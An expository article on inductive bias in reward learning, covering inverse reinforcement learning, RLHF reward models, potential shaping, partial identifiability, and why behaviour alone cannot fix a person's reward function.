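# Inductive bias in reward learning: how a learner's assumptions decide what a learned reward function means

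## Why data alone does not fix an objective

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers an objective from evidence about what people want, instead of being given one by a programmer. The evidence may be recordings of people doing a task, or their judgments about which of two results is better. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write the objective down themselves. They can score a chess game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for a clean table or a helpful answer. Many objectives usually fit the same evidence equally well, so something besides the evidence has to determine which one the program learns. That also determines what the system will pursue in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

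### Rewards, policies and returns

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or response, with higher numbers meaning better. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. For example, a cyclist riding home from work can take a busy road or back streets. The busy road has two stages, with rewards of −1 for the traffic and +10 for reaching home. The back streets have three stages, with rewards of 0, 0 and +10. "Always take the busy road" and "always take the back streets" are two different policies.

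To compare them we need the return, which is the total reward collected over time. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the busy road has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.0 and the back streets have a slightly higher return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0.8, the returns are 7.0 and 6.4, so the busy road is better. Reinforcement learning methods search for a high-return policy by trial and error.

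An observer who only sees the cyclist turn into the back streets can't tell which rewards and discount factor led to that choice. The rider may have the rewards above and γ = 0.9. A less patient rider, with γ = 0.8, who dislikes traffic twice as much would make the same turn (6.4 for the back streets against 6.0 for the other route). So would a rider who is indifferent to traffic but likes the trees.

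### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with work in econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices in much the same way. Learning a reward has an advantage over plain imitation because the reward can guide behaviour in situations outside the demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

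Inferring what a person wants from their choices requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how those choices arise from what the person wants. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best option, which real people do not. A common replacement is Boltzmann rationality, one of the models analysed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023). It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

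Suppose the cyclist takes the back streets on 73 days out of 100. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap in value of 1.0 between the two routes, while one that assumes β = 10 infers a gap of 0.1. Both learners see the same trips, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed β.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who could not write an ideal answer can often say which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as one reason to go beyond training on human-written examples. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. Then they collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to output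 a number for any prompt and answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in a textbook with the same main title, describes RLHF as one part of a longer post-training process that also includes instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Within that process, RLHF is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to measure.

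A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links the comparisons to the reward. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by modelling a noisy judge, who perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail), the formula follows exactly. So Bradley-Terry is a behavioural model, an assumption about people, though in practice it tends to look like a technical detail of the loss function.

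Liu and colleagues use a record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check a recent source, and the human judge preferred that answer. If the two answers have illustrative rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the recorded preference a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Adding 100 to both rewards makes them 100.5 and 101.5, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is unchanged.

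Training selects the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. That probability depends only on differences between rewards, so no number of comparisons can determine their overall level. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function is generally not unique, though fixing the reward of one reference option can make it unique.

The last step of RLHF is indifferent to the level too. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. The best policy under that objective gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

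π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ),

where π_ref is the reference model's own probability. A constant added to every reward multiplies all these terms by the same factor, and the factor drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through a small problem about whether to keep or replace an engine. The recovered rewards for the two actions differ by the correct amount in each state, but both are 0.76 too low for a low-mileage engine and 0.10 too high for a high-mileage one. This is harmless for a single decision, but a planner who used these rewards in a calculation over many years would overestimate the reward of high mileage relative to low mileage by about 0.86.

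### Two learners, one set of answers

The unknown constant is the mildest ambiguity in comparison data. In the PRISM record, the preferred answer is correct, but it is also much longer than its rival and more cautious, and one verdict cannot show which of these qualities won. Suppose a developer has four comparisons of roughly this kind:

| Comparison | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
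| 1 | correct, 60 words | wrong, 20 words |
| 2 | correct, 45 words | wrong, 15 words |
| 3 | correct, 80 words | wrong, 30 words |
| 4 | correct, 50 words | wrong, 25 words |

One learner arrives at the rule "2 points if correct, otherwise 0", and another at "2 points if longer than 40 words, otherwise 0". Both rules put the preferred answer 2 points ahead in every row, so they fit the table equally well, with a probability of 0.88 for each recorded preference and 0.60 for the whole table. They disagree on a fifth pair, a correct answer of 10 words against a wrong one of 70. The probability that the correct answer is preferred is 0.88 under the accuracy rule and 0.12 under the length rule.

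The learner's inductive bias, not the data in the table, decided between the rules. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The word is not pejorative here. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which a learner needs some preference among functions to generalise, and any such preference works better on some problems than on others. Without a bias, the learner would have no basis for a prediction about the fifth pair.

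In reward learning, the bias enters at several points. One is the set of candidate rewards. If a route learner's features include time and traffic but not hills, it will have to attribute a cyclist's avoidance of a hill to something else. Another is the behavioural model, as the two values of β showed.

Builders of reward models for language usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small component that turns its internal features into one number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the features. According to Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model supplies 4,096 features for each prompt and answer. A thousand comparisons fix at most a thousand score differences, so if only the weights are trained, infinitely many weightings produce the same differences on every recorded pair. Training is then likely to favor weightings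 that use information pretraining made easy to extract from the features.

Architecture also contributes. A convolutional network reuses the same weights across an image, so, at least by design, it responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a hard limit a restriction bias and contrasts it with a soft bias, which prefers some solutions without ruling any out. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data points lie on a straight line, countless wavy curves also fit them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. The remaining source is the training procedure, for which *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the starting weights, the optimiser, the stopping point, the regularisation and the loss function.

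These influences can favour different rules. In the table above, a preference for simple rules would probably lead the network to reward length, since it can count words more easily than it can check facts. A pretrained representation that already separates true statements from false ones might lead it to reward accuracy instead.

In general, even a clever inductive bias cannot make up for ambiguous data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an inductive bias as a function that takes any possible body of data and returns one reward compatible with it. They prove that no such function can guarantee the right result for every possible true reward, unless the data would have guaranteed it anyway. If two people with different wishes would produce identical data, the learner returns the same reward for both, so it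 must be wrong about at least one of them when their wishes call for different actions. If a rough answer is enough, a bias that always picks the middle of the compatible set can at most halve the worst-case error. A bias therefore helps only if it suits the people the system actually serves, and the training data cannot be used to check whether it does.

### What a learned reward means

The accuracy rule and the length rule fit the training data equally well but have different meanings. We take the meaning of a learned reward to be the features of the world that raise or lower it across situations, including situations outside training. The label developers give the reward, such as "helpfulness", does not affect its meaning in this sense. We can test what a reward means by changing one feature and holding the others fixed, for example by adding forty words of filler to a wrong answer. If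 the score rises, length is a spurious feature, one that accompanied the true reward in training but is not part of what the principal (the person or group whose wishes the reward should capture) values.

The definition should cover situations outside training because the final step of RLHF pushes the language model into them. The optimiser shifts the model towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that a person compared. If the target is the length rule, a true answer of 70 words scores no better than a false one of the same length. The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows this shift but does not correct its direction. Lambert therefore calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in that may differ from what people want.

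### Three kinds of failure

A learned reward can go wrong because the learner had too little data, and more of the same data fixes this failure. Suppose that in a large pool of comparisons, one in a thousand sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Four comparisons drawn at random will almost certainly include none of these. Ten thousand will include about ten, which is normally enough to separate a rule that rewards accuracy from one that rewards length, even with noisy judges.

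More data does not help when the pool contains no pairs that separate the accuracy rule from the length rule, perhaps because everyone who supplied correct answers also wrote at length. Every new row then fits both rules equally well. The reward is only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would only narrow the candidates to a set, called the ambiguity class. Separating the two rules requires a different kind of data. A single verdict for a short correct answer over a long wrong one is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under the accuracy rule as under the length rule. Some ambiguity remains even with complete knowledge of an expert's behaviour, but Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does no harm if every reward in the class leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

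The third failure, misspecification, is a wrong assumption about the people who produced the data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, and Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect a model free of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes, assumes that people have perfect estimates of how good each option is and err only in acting on them.

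Extra data can make the effects of misspecification worse. Suppose the cyclist rides the busy road every day because they do not know about the back streets. A learner that assumes the cyclist knows both routes will infer that they do not mind traffic, or even like it. Each trip will strengthen this inference, and after a thousand trips the learner will be nearly certain but still wrong. Asking the cyclist one question about the back streets would help more than recording another thousand trips.

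## What a perfectly observed expert leaves undetermined

Suppose a program has observed an expert long enough to learn exactly how often the expert takes each action in each situation, and has a correct model of how the expert chooses actions given a reward function. The program still cannot determine the expert's reward function, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour.

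### Explanations that fit any behaviour

The simplest example is a reward function that assigns the same value to every outcome. Any behavior is optimal under this reward, so it explains a chess champion's moves and a beginner's equally well.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

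(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities between states under action a, and P_π holds those under the expert's policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expert's expected return from each state. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the expert's policy leads, on average, to better states. If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for any environment and policy.

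Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another degenerate explanation, a reward for doing whatever the expert did. Giving the agent one point for each of the expert's actions and zero for any other would reproduce the expert's behavior perfectly, but this reward only restates the data.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. As Amin and Singh describe it, the rule selects the reward that gives the expert's actions the largest total margin over the next-best alternatives, after subtracting a penalty for the size of the rewards. A constant reward scores badly because its margins are all zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty pushes the learner towards rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This is an explicit inductive bias, and it may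 be sensible, but the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

### Potential shaping

Other alternatives are harder to dismiss as degenerate. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. In effect, the agent receives a credit on entering a state and repays it on leaving. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

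(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If the sequence ends, the final state has a potential of zero by convention.) The return of every course of action from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The unknown constant in comparison data is a special case, since giving every state the same potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

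A small example shows how different two such rewards can look. From a state s₀, an agent can go left, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, or right, which gives no reward and leads to a state s₁. The only action in s₁ ends the episode with a reward of 1.5. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 4 at s₁ and zero elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Shaping added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
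| Left from s₀ | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Right from s₀ | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Exit from s₁ | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −2.5 |

Going right is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 under the true reward and 2 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 0.75 under the shaped reward. Going left is worth 1 under both. With either reward, an optimal expert therefore goes left, and a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes left 56% of the time, even though the exit is worth 1.5 under the true reward and −2.5 under the shaped one.

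### Redistribution across outcomes

A second kind of hidden change arises when an action can have several outcomes. It raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's expected immediate reward the same. It also allows any change to the reward for transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state.

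Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right lands on the square directly to the right, the one diagonally up and right, or the one diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal square on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second function, the same as under the first. Trying to move up or down gives an average of zero under both, so an expert on the slippery floor would behave identically with either reward function.

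### What each kind of data leaves open

These two changes, together with a few others, describe the ambiguity of most common kinds of reward data. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function that maps each reward function to everything a learner could ever observe. Two reward functions belong to the same ambiguity class if they map to the same observations.

Skalse and Abate analyse three models of the expert: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy. The maximum-causal-entropy expert maximises return plus a bonus for keeping choices random. They suggest that this is a plausible model of people with limited ability to plan, who tend to avoid strategies that a small mistake would ruin. For example, such a person might take a direct train even if a journey with two tight connections were slightly faster.

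| What the learner observes without limit | Changes to the reward that it can never detect |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a maximum-causal-entropy expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to transitions the agent can never reach |
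| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions and multiplication by a positive constant; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | As for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, plus multiplication by a positive constant |

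A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The noisy comparisons follow the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because some compare a single step with an empty fragment, which directly reveals that step's reward. Comparisons between two complete answers to one prompt include no such comparison, so they leave the overall level of reward unknown.

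The table shows that, oddly, a learner can infer more from noisy choices than from perfect ones. If an optimal expert goes left, the learner can infer only that right is worth less, which could mean 0.99 or −1,000. If a Boltzmann-rational expert goes left 56% of the time, a learner that knows β can infer that the gap between the two values is 0.25. The noisy choices also rule out the constant reward, under which a Boltzmann-rational expert would take every action equally often. These inferences require the noise to have exactly the assumed form, which is a strong assumption about real people.

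For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, Cao and colleagues describe the whole class in one formula. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then fits the expert's policy π and gives each state the value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where λ is the weight on randomness, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the example, with λ = 1, setting v(s₀) to 1.58 and v(s₁) to 1.5 returns the true rewards of 1, 0 and 1.5. Keeping v(s₀) and changing v(s₁) to −2.5 returns the shaped rewards of 1, 2 and −2.5. The count of unknowns makes this unsurprising. The reward function contains three numbers and the expert's policy only one, the frequency of going left, so two remain free. In general, there is one free number for every state.

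This ambiguity is harmless if developers use the learned reward in the environment where the expert acted, with the same discount factor. Every reward in the Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy class then ranks all policies identically. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Data from these two experts also determine the constant, which a planner does not need.

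Observing an optimal expert gives less information about the reward. The rewards consistent with the expert's behavior all share the same best policies, but they can rank other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues point out that this may matter in practice, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the others sensibly.

### When conditions change

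Problems arise when the learned reward is used in a new setting. Suppose the developers in the example want to plan for a more patient agent, with γ = 0.9. Under the true reward, going right is now worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which beats the 1 for going left. Under the shaped reward, going right is worth 2 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −0.25. The two rewards were equivalent at γ = 0.5, but they now make opposite actions optimal.

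The credit and the repayment no longer cancel, because the shaping used one discount factor and the planner uses another. Under the shaped reward, going right is worth 1.5γ + 4(0.5 − γ), and the second term vanishes only when γ is 0.5. Going right is the better choice under the true reward when γ is above 2/3, but under the shaped reward when γ is below 0.4, so greater patience now makes going right less attractive instead of more.

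A tiny change in the discount factor can be enough to change which action is optimal under one reward but not the other. With a potential of −50 at s₁, going right is still worth 0.75 under both rewards at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.51, it is worth 0.765 under the true reward and 1.265 under the shaped reward, so the optimal actions again differ.

A change in how the environment responds to actions has the same effect. On a dry version of the grid, where the agent always moves where it aims, the first reward function gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. For any choice of expected immediate rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function in the expert's ambiguity class produces exactly those values in the new environment. They give the example of a robot trained in a simulation whose physics differ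 slightly from the real world's.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards in a given environment on a scale from 0 to 1. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and changes of scale do not affect this distance. At 0, the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite order. A small distance guarantees low regret, meaning that optimising one reward when the other is true loses little compared with the best available policy. A large distance makes high regret possible.

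They then calculate the diameter of each ambiguity class, which is the largest distance between any two of its members. For all three standard experts, the diameter is 1 in any environment whose transition probabilities differ at all from those in training. It is also 1 for any new discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect what happens next. Whatever the true reward is, its class contains others that look the same in training and differ greatly from it after the change.

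Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's argument that a model of how people behave under one economic policy will mispredict their behaviour under another, because people adjust their decisions to the rules they face. Predicting behaviour under new rules requires knowing the rewards behind it, which behaviour under a single set of rules does not determine.

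### What an inductive bias can guarantee

A learner nevertheless returns one reward, so something has to select it. Skalse and Abate's theorem that no inductive bias can make up for ambiguous data becomes more precise with some notation. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce, and write the bias as a function I, with f(I(x)) = x because the reward it returns must fit the data x. Let g(R) be whatever the developers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy at γ = 0.9. The bias is good enough for this purpose if

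g(I(f(R*))) = g(R*) for every possible true reward R*.

They prove that this holds if and only if all the rewards within each ambiguity class give the same g. If the rewards in a class agree on g, it does not matter which one the learner picks. Conversely, people who produce the same data get the same learned reward, which can give the right g for all of them only if their true rewards give the same g.

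The condition on the classes does not depend on I, so for a given kind of data and a given use, either every bias is good enough or none is. In the example, suppose one person has the true reward and another has the shaped reward, and both go left 56% of the time at γ = 0.5. When the learned reward is then used at γ = 0.9, a learner that returns the true reward for this behaviour will send the second person right, with a regret of 1.25, and a learner that returns the shaped reward will send the first person left, with a regret of 0.35.

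A bias can at most halve the worst-case error of an approximate answer, and the proof is equally short. Let δ be the diameter of a class, and let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards in the class that are δ apart. For any reward M the learner returns, the distance from R₁ to M plus the distance from M to R₂ is at least δ, so the error is at least δ/2 for at least one of these true rewards.

A saving of half isn't much help when the diameter is 1. In Skalse and Abate's measure, the only reward halfway between two exactly opposite rewards ranks all policies equally. Any reward that ranks some policies above others is at least 0.71 away from one of the two. The safest compromise is therefore something like the constant reward from the start of this section, which is no use to a planner. Skalse and Abate conclude that a bias could improve the guarantee mainly where diameters are small but not zero, whereas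 in most of the cases they analyse the diameter is either zero or very large.

All of these results quantify over every possible true reward. They rule out a bias that works for everyone, but they do not show that a bias makes no difference to what a learner learns, or that all biases do equally well on the people a system is likely to meet. In the example, call the three unknown rewards L for left, r for right and e for the exit. The expert's behaviour at γ = 0.5 establishes only that

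L − r − 0.5e = 0.25.

At γ = 0.9 the advantage of going left becomes 0.25 − 0.4e, so going left is better only if e is below 0.625. The data contain no information about e, so its value comes from the learner's assumptions.

Cao and colleagues observe that many methods based on maximum entropy implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted, which amounts to giving every state the same value v. Setting v to zero in the example makes e zero, and the learner concludes that left is better at every discount factor. At γ = 0.9, this conclusion is wrong for the person with the true reward and right for the person with the shaped one.

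Skalse and Abate consider restricting the true reward and the learned reward to the same set, which can reduce or eliminate the ambiguity. Restricting only the true reward does not help, because each true reward still has misleading alternatives that the learner might choose. The theorem shows that restricting only the learner does not help either.

One example is the set of rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the outcome. No two of these differ by S′-redistribution alone, so that source of ambiguity is gone. But the set also excludes the reward function of a gambler whose reward for placing a bet depends on whether it wins.

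Another example is the set of rewards that are nonzero on only one transition. Adding a potential usually changes the reward on several transitions, so the result is no longer in the set. In the worked example, only three such rewards fit the expert: 0.25 for going left, −0.25 for going right, or −0.5 for the exit. All three favour left at every discount factor. If the expert's reward is in this set, a learner that assumes so can safely apply its conclusion at other discount factors. If the expert has the true reward from the table, the same learner will be wrong at γ = 0.9, and it could not have detected the error from the 56% it observed.

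Assuming a limit on the size of rewards can also help, at least against small changes in γ. At γ = 0.51, the advantage of going left is 0.25 − 0.01e, so going right is better only if the exit reward e is greater than 25. A learner could safely ignore that possibility if rewards were known not to exceed 10. At γ = 0.9, the same limit doesn't help, because an exit reward of 0.7 is enough to make going right better.

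In practice nobody knows for certain which set the true reward belongs to, but a probability may be enough. Suppose the true reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, with at least 95% probability. Suppose also that the learner returns a sparse reward whenever one fits, and that the remaining ambiguity among sparse rewards is harmless. Then, by Skalse and Abate's argument, the learned reward will be good enough with at least 95% probability. The same reasoning applies to rewards of low complexity. The 95% estimate has to be based on knowledge about people and their goals, since the expert's behaviour would look the same if the true reward were not sparse.

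A bias that suits the true reward may still fail to recover it if several sparse rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh ran simulations on a ten-by-ten grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner saw the complete policy of an optimal agent in a single maze and chose a reward by Ng and Russell's rule, which uses a penalty to favour sparse rewards. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes and a range of penalties. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the largest error on any square was more than 5. This measure is harsh, because one badly estimated square counts as much as a hundred, and the learned reward might still produce reasonable behaviour. But the result suggests that the small rewards affected the agent's behaviour too little for a preference for sparsity to recover them.

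### Evidence from several environments

Instead of making a better guess, a learner can use more informative data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each distinguishes some reward functions that the other cannot. Within one environment, the gain may be small because most common sources leave similar things undetermined. The researchers expect a larger gain from observing the same agent in different environments.

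Amin and Singh illustrate the idea with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, may be mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the original maze. Moving the walls distinguishes between them, and one new layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent stays wherever it goes and has a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

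Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate every state's reward relative to the best and worst states. Their method first finds those two states by a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, and one environment can test many pairs. At every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The next environment worsens the odds at states where the agent gambled and improves them where it stayed. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state at once. With 100 states, roughly 20 environments would locate each reward to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

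The reward's zero point and unit of measurement remain undetermined, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are indistinguishable from 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For rewards that depend only on the state, this ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that differ only in zero point and unit lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, since an indifferent agent might do anything. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only for agents that are not indifferent.

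They consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have such complete control over an environment. When the experimenter has a fixed list of environments to choose from, they propose picking at each step the one guaranteed to shrink the set of compatible rewards the most. To come close to the best result possible with n environments, this method needs n times a logarithmic factor of them.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because the noise in a maximum-causal-entropy expert's choices conveys more than an optimal expert's decisions. The expert must have the same reward in both, and the environments must differ enough in their discount factors or transition probabilities. The reward is then unique up to a constant. In the worked example, an expert with the true reward and λ = 1 would go left 56% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 41% of the time at γ = 0.9. The shaped reward predicts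 78% for the second figure, so the new data rule it out. Together, the two frequencies give

L − r − 0.5e = 0.25 and L − r − 0.9e = −0.35.

Subtracting one from the other gives e = 1.5, so L is 1 more than r. Adding the same amount to both L and r would still go undetected, but it would not change the choice at any discount factor.

The calculation also shows why the environments should not be too similar. To find e, the learner divides the change in the expert's preference by the change in γ. If sampling error shifts one of the estimated gaps by 0.01, the estimate of e is off by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, but by 1 when they are 0.5 and 0.51. Cao and colleagues make the same point generally and recommend checking that the system of equations is well conditioned, so that small errors in the data do not become large errors in the reward.

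An assistant that works for one person over a long time may get this variety without deliberate experiments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a human in a series of tasks. Whenever it does something clearly worse than the human would have done, the human is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to keep these surprises few. This approach corrects the agent after deployment instead of guaranteeing its behaviour beforehand, so it is acceptable only where a surprise does little harm.

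All of these methods assume that the person's reward stays the same across environments. But a cyclist who moves to a city with worse drivers may come to dislike traffic more. Trips in the two cities would then reflect different rewards, and a learner that combined them might find no single reward that fits both, or infer one that doesn't describe the cyclist in either city.

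## Why a preference for simple explanations does not recover a person's values

The results on perfectly observed experts assume that the learner knows how the expert chooses actions. But people forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete list of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if the learner has to infer these biases along with the reward, behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward. They also argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, would not lead the learner to the right reward.

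### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers everything about how the person turns wishes into actions, including skill, false beliefs and biases. Perfect optimisation is one planner and Boltzmann rationality is another. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

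p(R) = π.

Even if the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and so has no shortage of data, it can't find the person's reward function R. Any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores it and always returns the person's policy π, so every reward function fits every policy. In Amin and Singh's maze, moving the walls revealed a second rewarding square, but that inference relied on the agent taking the shortest path. When the planner is unknown, the learner can attribute any new behaviour to the planner instead of the reward.

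The same gap appears in Bayesian terms. The probability of the observed policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The learner needs P(p), the prior probability of each planner, before it can say how well any reward explains the behaviour.

Consider a person who chooses tea over coffee every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate, and for this person they look like this:

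| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an assistant maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: choose tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy: choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |

All three pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly. The greedy pair's reward gives a point for whatever the person does, which looks right here only because choosing tea was presumably not a mistake. If the same person always leaves their umbrella at home on rainy days and gets soaked, the reward gives a point for that too, and an assistant maximising it might hide the umbrella. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may learn irrationalities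 as values in this way and then optimise for them.

### The half-maximal regret bound

To show how bad such a mistake could be, Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that observe a corrupted version of their true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the corruption could take any form, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy available. An unknown planner can distort the evidence about a reward just as arbitrarily, so the same bound applies.

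The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose an assistant serves 100 breakfasts, and the true reward is either 1 for tea and 0 for coffee or the reverse, with the person's behaviour compatible with both. If the assistant serves tea n times, its return is n under the first reward and 100 − n under the second, so its regret is 100 − n or n, respectively. The larger of these is always at least 50, which is half the worst possible regret. The most cautious policy serves each drink 50 times and has a regret of 50 under either reward, whereas a policy that serves only one drink risks a regret of 100.

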